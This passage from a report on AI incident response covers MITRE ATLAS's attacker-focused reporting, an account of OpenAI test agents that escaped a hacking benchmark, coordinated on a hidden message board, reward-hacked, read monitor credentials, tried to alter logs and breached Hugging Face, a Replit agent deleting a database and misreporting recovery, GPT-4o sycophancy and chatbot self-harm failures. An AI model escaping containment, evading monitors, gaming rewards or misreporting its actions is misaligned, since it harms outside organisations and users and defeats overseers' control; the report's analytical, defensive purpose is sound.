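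A similar exposure in August 2026 received that kind of record. According to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026), the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than nine million image files, including photographs of adults and children, that the people-search service ClarityCheck had left in storage anyone could open. ATLAS could record little more than Fowler's discovery, because he had no defenses to get past. OECD's *ClarityCheck AI-Powered Face Search Service Exposes 9 Million Biometric Images* (2026) instead treats the misconfigured storage as a malfunction and describes the risks of privacy loss and identity theft.

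Harm databases such as the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database record what went wrong and whom it hurt, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) shows by comparing their fields. ATLAS records the attacker's methods, so it is more useful than these databases for stopping the next attacker but less useful for finding out who needs help.

### An accident with no adversary

ATLAS could list Fowler and Hussein in the actor field, but the Replit case has no obvious person to list. A coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, with no sign that an attacker or a researcher was involved.

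Three of MITRE's four kinds of information are easy to supply. The affected AI artifact is the agent, along with the model it ran on. The affected system is the database, and the affected user is Lemkin, who also detected the problem. The fourth, the attacker, would be left blank, but the form has few required fields, so Replit could presumably still submit a report.

The event is hard to classify in ATLAS. The nearest tactic is Impact, because the deletion destroyed data. But if an analyst picks a technique for how adversaries destroy data, other companies may search their logs for an intruder who doesn't exist. Naming the agent as the attacker would be just as misleading, since Replit supplied it and Lemkin had asked it to work on the project.

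Some of the mitigations in ATLAS would help a company even if the incident was coded wrongly. For example, requiring a person's approval before an agent can delete a live database protects the data from both a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. But the company wouldn't learn how often the agent ignored instructions, which it would need to know before using the same agent.

The reporter could use free text to describe the code freeze, the earlier violations and the agent's false claim that recovery was impossible, but software couldn't easily match that description with similar accidents. The incident object in STIX 2.1 is a placeholder with little more than a name and a description, so MITRE would have to add its own fields.

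*The Agent Incident Registry* proposes some suitable fields. Each record must give the agent's role, its degree of autonomy, the tools it could use, how the incident began, what happened to the guardrails and what evidence supports the account. Lemkin's freeze would go under guardrails, as an instruction that failed to stop the agent. A record of this failure doesn't need to include an attacker.

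ATLAS and ATT&CK fit an agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative better than they fit the Replit agent, because the intruding agent may steal a password or exploit a flaw as a human would. Analysts can label those steps with technique codes and warn others about them. But the codes wouldn't explain why the agent broke in, which is the main question in a control incident.

MITRE has studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS to find the techniques "that adversaries rely on". This is a sensible way to study hijacked agents, but it would probably miss an agent that caused damage without an adversary's involvement.

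### Attacks or accidents?

MITRE has repeated its broad description of the initiative. Sundar's *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (2025) describes a plan for 2025 to share anonymized information about "attacks and failures". Nothing suggests that MITRE would reject a report of an accident, and the short form makes one easy to submit. But most of the other evidence suggests that the initiative focuses on attacks.

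Under the predecessor's rules, contributors of new case studies were asked to consider whether an attack had exploited a vulnerability and compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a commercial system. Those rules are old and applied to public cases, so they don't settle what the confidential initiative accepts. But neither of the two examples that Liaghati and Baker gave at the initiative's launch was an accident. They labeled one "Incident - Malicious Attack by an Adversary" and the other an exercise. Liaghati also told IT Brew that the initiative would meet a need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild".

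When the published cases involve an AI system behaving badly, it is usually because an attacker caused or exploited the behavior. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of release after it posted offensive tweets. ATLAS includes the case because Twitter users had deliberately fed Tay material that it learned from. If Tay had produced the same tweets without this manipulation, the harm to the public would have been the same, but there would have been no poisoning attack to classify.

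As another example, coding assistants sometimes malfunction by recommending a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can find a name that a model tends to invent, publish malware under that name and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. ATLAS has separate techniques for finding the name and publishing the malware. A programmer who only loses time looking for the missing package has experienced the same malfunction but has no attack to report.

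MITRE takes the adversary's view mainly because it uses a method called threat-informed defense, which Liaghati and Baker define as applying a deep understanding of "adversary tradecraft and technology" to improve defenses. The method works because attackers reuse techniques, so a defense against one technique can protect many organizations. Liaghati and Baker also point to ATT&CK's success in giving security professionals a common language, which CISA and the FBI use in their advisories. If every bad answer from a chatbot became a technique, ATLAS could lose much of the clarity that a common language provides.

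In their slides, they list security as one part of AI assurance, separate from safety, fairness and reliability, and say that the talk will focus on security. When IT Brew asked about other reporting schemes, Liaghati said the problems were big enough that "everybody can be working on different pieces".

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of content safety and multi-agent systems. ATLAS has since added many agent techniques, and MITRE can reasonably leave coverage of offensive or dangerous output to others.

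The defense is weaker for the incident sharing initiative, because MITRE invited reports of accidents. MITRE also knows how to collect them, since it modeled the initiative on ASIAS, an aviation scheme that helps identify hazards, most of which involve no attacker. The initiative keeps reports confidential, as aviation reporting does, but takes its record format from cybersecurity.

An attacker field isn't essential even in reports of attacks. *Position* (2024), which proposes a reporting scheme for AI security incidents, leaves the collection of information about the attacker as a question for later research. MITRE could ask each reporter whether anyone attacked the system and, if not, ask instead what the system was supposed to do, what it did instead, whom it affected and how often the failure recurs. Until MITRE makes that change, a company reporting an accident can put those answers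 in the description and leave the attacker field blank.

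## Responding when an AI agent breaks into a system and nobody told it to

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. They got out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. This was a control incident for OpenAI, because its agents took significant uninstructed actions beyond the limits it had set, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which did not know who was behind it for about a week.

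OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the fullest account of the company's side. It relies on OpenAI's own logs and its own judgment of its staff, although outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked key findings.

### Warnings before the break-in

From mid-May, agents working on separate tasks left notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had not intended the server for this and calls the notes a "message board". Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

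On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which will answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity eventually overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders found signs that an unauthorized user had administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with tighter limits. On July 6, OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The tests resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

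For an ordinary intrusion, this would have been a fairly good response. The team removed the intruder's access, kept the evidence and told the software's maker within a day or so. But OpenAI then restarted tests of agents that were still inclined to look for another way out. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and the company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Some of the decisions look worse in hindsight. The advice on June 27 is easier to defend than the restart on July 7, because a port sweep is roughly what a hacking test should produce, while by July 7 responders had already found that one of OpenAI's own servers had been taken over.

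### Two investigations of one intrusion

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. In between, they ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for other internal systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and said it had notified law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

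Hugging Face knew the intruder was an AI agent, but could not tell from that whether there was a human attacker. A criminal can start an autonomous agent and leave it running, and the victim's logs might look much like those from a test that went wrong. Reporting a crime was therefore sensible. Only the operator could show what task the agents had been given.

Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open AI model, in its own investigation, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security training organization SANS has since drawn up readiness questions based on the incident, including whether a company could switch to AI capacity it controls if its usual provider refused to process evidence during an attack. A provider's safeguards might block such evidence because an exploit looks the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it.

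On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its own systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym but saw no connection to Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services.

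The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

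OpenAI announced this on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This behavior fits OpenAI's explanation, but a human thief trying to avoid detection would also be careful. OpenAI's records of the agents' tasks and reasoning are much better evidence that nobody directed the attack.

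### Containing a model as well as a machine

OpenAI began with ordinary containment and eradication on July 20. Responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for this kind of work.

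In most intrusions, the response team can stop once it has removed the intruder and closed the way in. OpenAI also had to deal with the two models involved, because it owned them and could have restarted them on a clean machine. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the activity.

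By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

That last discovery shows why a response team needs an up-to-date list of model versions as well as a list of machines. Otherwise, it may rebuild every server correctly but leave a copy of the same model running elsewhere.

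### Separate lessons for security and alignment

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment here means whether a model pursues its task as its developer intended. The technical report covers alignment lessons and security lessons in separate sections, and the two lead to different fixes.

The main security lesson is that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can share discoveries, try many approaches at once and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't open the whole system. It also wants AI agents to test those controls continually, because ordinary changes to a network can create new gaps.

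These lessons would apply just as well if a criminal had been running the agents. The alignment lessons concern why they attacked at all.

OpenAI attributes much of the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get credit for a task. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely in future. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

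Unsolved tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Hard tasks tend to need more reasoning, so these two effects may overlap.

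Agents need to learn to stop and report failure when a task is impossible. Removing or labeling impossible tasks before a test could be an easy fix, but OpenAI says it cannot ensure that every problem in a large training run is solvable, and customers will also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

OpenAI also tested its product safeguards in preliminary experiments by running ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product. The tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its level in a plainer research setup. That is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

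The result is less helpful for testing, because OpenAI turns off some safeguards during hacking tests to find out what a model can do without them. The test environment therefore has to contain the model even when it misbehaves, which is a security problem. Better alignment would reduce how often agents try to break out.

OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has updates from July to September. The company now describes cybersecurity incidents as one possible result of misalignment.

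### OpenAI's plan for one response process

OpenAI found that its agents' actions did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. Recognizing the problem required people from alignment, safety, security and the teams that train models. OpenAI now plans to centralize the process by adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

The protocol will set severity levels and define which behaviors staff must escalate at each level. OpenAI's examples include agents trying to get around a boundary, coordinating without permission or defeating another company's security controls. The protocol will also specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

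OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

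This new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test, so it would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The on-call staff had found agents exchanging messages and reaching other systems, but they advised that stopping the test was not required.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff had received alerts on June 27 and July 5, yet the tests continued or soon restarted. The new rule about pausing therefore seems at least as important as earlier detection.

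Its weakness is that researchers will want higher thresholds if the monitors often stop expensive experiments for no good reason. OpenAI was still developing the severity framework when it published the plan, so the plan doesn't settle how high the thresholds will be.

### What came out later

Early public reports focused on Hugging Face. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. The August report describes two of the other places the agents used. One was an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents kept credentials and attack files from July 9 to 13. The other was a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Agents took control of the application and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

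The report also describes earlier activity on Hugging Face. On May 26, agents found six user credentials already exposed on the internet and used some of them to create a repository and set up an application on the site. OpenAI says this came from unrelated research work and that it has no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. Even so, OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they entered the company's production systems.

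Outside reviewers could say little about those weeks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period covers the break-in but not the May activity, the June 27 decision or the response after July 19.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations or websites over the summer. Headlines it links to describe Google's Gemini hacking three companies and a Meta model breaching an outside firm during security testing. Many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. That is a guess, but it would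 be hard to rule out without much better monitoring.

OpenAI's incident page, which has updates up to September, also covers other cases in which its models affected outsiders. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in remains the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified.

### Ten practices for control incidents

NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote voluntary practices for this kind of event and published them on October 16, 2026. NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table lists all ten practices, with the ordinary security work each resembles and the main complication an AI agent adds.

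| Stage | Practice | Ordinary equivalent | What an AI agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limited permissions and network access | Agents may coordinate or exceed their task |
| Prepare | 2. Organizational readiness | Response plans and drills | Severity scores must cover uninstructed actions |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Intrusion detection | The intruder may be an approved workload |
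| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | Protecting logs and sensors | The agent may interfere with its own monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving logs | Prompts, reasoning and messages also matter |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Isolating machines | Other copies of the model may be running |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Checking restored systems | The same model may look for another way out |
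| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Notifying customers and suppliers | The operator may have to tell a stranger that its agent was the intruder |
| Report | 9. Notice to government | Reporting intrusions | There may be no attacker to investigate |
| Report | 10. Public information | Security advisories | Others need to know how the model behaved |

Much of this is established practice. NIST, NSA and CISA link individual measures to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and build on its general incident response guide. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026) matches the practices to device inventories, anomaly detection and network visibility in industrial systems. The overlap is real, though Nozomi has a reason to emphasize it because it sells products for that work.

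Familiar ways to prepare include giving each agent only the access it needs, limiting its network connections to an approved list and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after one use, which would make it harder for agents to leave notes for each other.

The agencies advise companies to tell agents the scope of their task and any rules of engagement. OpenAI's experiment with the Codex instructions suggests that a model may respond to this kind of guidance, which a human criminal would ignore. The agencies also want companies to restrict channels through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

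Companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. Both people and AI systems should test the controls before use. Companies should use AI testers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems, since a tester might cause the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

The severity scores in practice 2 are one of the clearest additions. NIST, NSA and CISA say severity could depend on what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected internal or external systems. On those factors, the May notes might have scored low and the takeover of OpenAI's server in early July much higher, even though no other company had yet lost anything. A score based only on outside damage would have missed the takeover until other companies were harmed.

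The same practice includes drills, a channel for affected outsiders to make reports, and partnerships with independent auditors. Critics disagree about whether small nonprofits such as METR are the right auditors.

**Detect.** Security teams routinely monitor for unexpected activity, but a company testing hacking skills also needs to distinguish unrequested hacking from the hacking it requested. This made the port sweep on June 27 hard to interpret. The company could check whether the activity is aimed at the assigned target.

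Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor other models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson's report describes the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone. It might make sense for AI to search the records and for people to decide what to do about serious alerts, as long as they have a short deadline.

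OpenAI did well to preserve the server's storage on July 5 before rebuilding, which probably helped it later reconstruct the activity of May and June. Shutdown was slower. The agencies want companies to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and to decide in advance when to use them. Such a policy could have saved some of the five and a half hours on July 19.

**Recover.** The check before restarting agents is probably the practice that would have helped Hugging Face most. An ordinary recovery team checks whether it has removed the intruder and repaired the flaw. After a control incident, the team also has to consider whether the same model could find another flaw. OpenAI blocked the known routes on July 5 and 6, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but that is weak evidence that many agents working over several days would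 also fail.

A better check would have been to run the most persistent model against the rebuilt environment with no real internet connection behind it, and to restart only if the barriers held. The guidance also calls for executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart work, after hearing the relevant risks. Executives who did not know about the message board could have learned of it that way, but this would not have helped much if their staff had not understood its importance.

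The last stage is reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Companies already notify all three after some ordinary intrusions, and legal deadlines may apply. They should now also be ready to report an agent's behavior even when nobody attacked the agent. The NSA (2026) encourages all organizations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

### Applying the reporting practices to July

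OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face as early as May. One of its internal teams saw unauthorized internet access around the time agents were using exposed Hugging Face credentials. If the team had traced the activity and reported it, Hugging Face could have disabled the credentials and checked what the agents had done.

This practice alone would probably not have prevented the break-in, because on July 10 agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. But it would have given Hugging Face a reason to call OpenAI when an unknown AI agent appeared in July. It also depends on detection, since OpenAI could not report activity its staff had not traced.

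On July 6, OpenAI notified one relevant company, JFrog, about the software flaw. Under the October guidance, OpenAI would also have considered telling the government and the public about the agents. No other company was known to have been harmed, so a cautious lawyer might have advised waiting. A severity score that gave serious weight to the takeover would have strengthened the case for telling them.

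If OpenAI had notified the government on July 6, the notice could have helped ten days later, when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin. An official who had seen both reports might have asked OpenAI to check its tests. But Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, while OpenAI might have notified CISA or CAISI, so the benefit would have depended on those offices sharing their reports. OpenAI's account of the response mentions affected companies and outside advisers but no government agency.

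A public notice could have worked without that coordination. It might have said that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server and that OpenAI was looking for related activity elsewhere. OpenAI could have left out the technical flaw, which would have been dangerous to publish before JFrog had a patch.

Between July 13 and July 20, the channel for outside reports might have made the biggest difference. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's server, although OpenAI does not say when. If Hugging Face had found the name by July 16 and sent it to a team that handled control incidents, OpenAI could have learned of its involvement four days earlier. The two companies were in contact on July 17, but OpenAI was asking because it might have been a victim.

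OpenAI would have benefited from that, because it could have stopped ExploitGym before July 19, when agents read its secrets and gained control of more of its infrastructure. Hugging Face had already cut off the intruder by then, so its main benefit would have been learning several days sooner who had its data.

The reporting practices would have made less difference after the companies made the connection, because OpenAI quickly informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. The practices might have helped smaller victims more. OpenAI gives dates for its notices to Hugging Face and JFrog but not for any notice to the owners of the other accounts that its agents used. An incident lead following practice 8 could list every account and system that the agents touched and name someone to contact each owner.

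The connection was also easier to make because OpenAI had both developed the models and run the test. If a customer had been running the agents, Hugging Face might have had to find the customer as well as the developer. After a workshop, NIST listed coordination and responsibility among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair because the practices are written mainly for the organization whose agents got out. A company in Hugging Face's position still has to notice the intrusion, contain it and tell its customers before it knows whose agents they were. SANS suggests that companies add the scenario of a vendor's test getting out of control to their response plans and decide beforehand whom to call,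 what to request and what they owe their customers. If the intruder is an AI, they should request the agents' task, the model version, records of the agents' actions and confirmation that every copy has stopped.

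## Handling AI harms that involve no break-in

When an AI system hurts someone during ordinary use, there may be no stolen credentials to revoke or servers to rebuild, as there were after the Hugging Face intrusion. CISA's playbook doesn't cover risks to life and health, and the usual definitions of a cybersecurity incident mostly don't cover them either. Three documented cases illustrate who deals with these harms.

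### Three cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. On August 26, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans, according to Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal advocacy group.

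If the parents are right, OpenAI's software was the first to detect the danger. According to their figures, reported by Tech Policy Press, the company's filters flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its lawyers said that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family alleges that ChatGPT often failed to direct him to help, and both accounts could be true of a conversation that went on for months.

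The second case began two weeks after Raine's death. OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering and was supporting delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it, so OpenAI launched it. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing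 instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The third case involves unequal accuracy. In March 2020, Stanford researchers published a test of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems processed sound.

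A bad transcript can lead to a bad decision, for example if an employer scores job interviews from transcripts. Facial recognition errors have already had worse consequences. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Civil Liberties Union page that reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on the technology.

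*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked what the five speech recognition companies told investors. None named unequal performance as a risk, either before the study or in their next filings. The filings don't show whether the companies' engineers improved the systems.

| | Self-harm | GPT-4o update | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Allegedly OpenAI's filters, then the parents | Some expert testers, then users | University researchers |
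| Who received the complaint | A California court | OpenAI | Nobody in particular; the researchers published their results |
| What followed | A lawsuit, and safety changes at OpenAI | New instructions, then a full rollback | No mention of the risk in the companies' next filings |
| Role of a security body | None known | None known | None known |

### How often somebody meant harm

Allmendinger and colleagues also provide the best recent figures on intent. They combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, and classified 3,828 of them (43%) under malicious actors and misuse. The other 57% fell into categories such as discrimination, false information, privacy and system failure.

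These figures don't divide attacks from accidents very neatly. The 57% includes attacks on AI systems, such as one in April 2026, when hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts. The 43% includes scams and fake intimate images, which don't require a break-in.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the coding. It read each record and the linked articles, chose one of 24 risk types and gave a supporting quotation. The rules generally put an incident in the malicious category if a person had deliberately used AI to cause harm. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels matched a human coder's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. A second model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and its risk types largely matched the first model's, but both models came from the same developer and could make some of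 the same mistakes.

Intent is also among the harder things to classify. For example, a single fake political video with no known maker counts as false information, even though somebody probably made it on purpose. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that the distinction between improper and malicious use was among those its coders agreed on least. Intent also complicates the Raine case. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, reports that the family's side accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct for removing suicide safeguards to increase engagement. If a court accepted that claim, the case would involve intent but no attacker.

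The proportions are very different for incidents involving large companies. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Only 8% of the matched incidents were malicious use, while failures and limitations of the AI system made up 30%, compared with 13% of all incidents. One reason is that nearly half of the malicious incidents named no organization that had supplied or used the AI. A large company's incident lead should probably expect far more malfunctions, relative to malicious use, than the 43% suggests.

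All three databases depend heavily on the press, and about two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such records favor sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow and widespread harm. For example, a death that leads to a lawsuit is more likely to get into the news than years of slightly worse transcripts. But failed attacks also go unreported, so it is hard to say whether the bias raises or lowers the share of malicious incidents.

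### Where the response stages fail

Responders usually start by looking for indicators of compromise, such as suspicious network addresses, accounts or file hashes. In the Raine case, the address and account would have belonged to a teenager using the product normally. Matching hashes wouldn't help either, because a chatbot can word the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways. OpenAI's filters instead classified text by its meaning, so someone had to choose a confidence threshold and decide what should happen above it.

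Responders next have to find out how far the problem has spread. After an intrusion, they can list the machines the attacker reached, but for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, they have to estimate a rate. That estimate can be rough, as Mengesha and colleagues show in their study of how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
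|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds. The totals are probably too high because they apply failure rates from OpenAI's tests of especially challenging conversations to all such conversations. They also assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more believable, but the researchers' own model still gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that these conversations had become more common while the failure rate had fallen.

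Press reports would have revealed almost none of this. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and, after removing duplicates and general articles, were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025.

Containment is awkward because there is no intruder to remove, and the person using the account may be the one in danger. Suspending Raine's account would have stopped any harmful replies, but it could have cut him off from a tool that sometimes pointed him to help. Another option is to tell a parent, but *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, October 2026) describes researchers' finding that ChatGPT didn't alert parents to unsafe conversations promptly.

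There is often no single patch, either. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in about 60% of the challenging test conversations until July 2025. The figure fell to about 20% after GPT-5 came out in August and to 8% after an October update. Despite this large improvement, a security team would not normally close a ticket for a vulnerability that 8% of attempts could still exploit. The Raines also deny that the chatbot malfunctioned. They blame "deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and a company that still wants to defend such choices can't patch them.

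Recovery normally means restoring a clean backup. OpenAI did this with the flattering update by returning everyone to the earlier GPT-4o. But Raine had probably been using that same version, or a similar one, until his death two weeks earlier. Restoring it fixed the sudden increase in flattery but, if his parents' allegations are right, did not remove the danger to vulnerable users.

### Sharing facts with the people harmed

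In an ordinary intrusion, the victim usually owns the damaged system. A bank with an intruder in its network, for example, has the logs, employs the responders and decides whom to tell. The Raines and the speakers whom the software misheard owned none of the systems involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* examined a broader range of generative AI incidents and found that the people harmed were often not even users of the system.

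Security teams have good reason to share information in closed groups, since an attacker who reads a warning can change tactics. That reason doesn't apply when a speech recognizer has a high error rate for Black speakers, because there is no attacker to warn. Publishing the error rate may even lead the vendor to fix it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier audit of commercial AI products, whose vendors narrowed the accuracy gaps after the auditors published them.

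Companies rarely volunteer such facts. Of the 1,901 incidents matched to company filings, the company itself reported fewer than 2%. When companies did disclose the type of risk relevant to an AI failure, they mostly described the danger to themselves, such as lawsuits or lost revenue, without mentioning people the system might hurt.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep incident records internal, outsiders can't analyze them or hold the developers accountable. Public databases help, but they weren't designed mainly for victims. The AI Incident Database, for example, is aimed primarily at product managers, risk officers and engineers, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

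Some secrecy is still justified, because conversations about suicide are intensely private and publishing them in detail could endanger other people. A company could instead publish the model version, the kind of failure, how often it happened and what has changed since. It could give the family the full record separately.

### What carries over from security work

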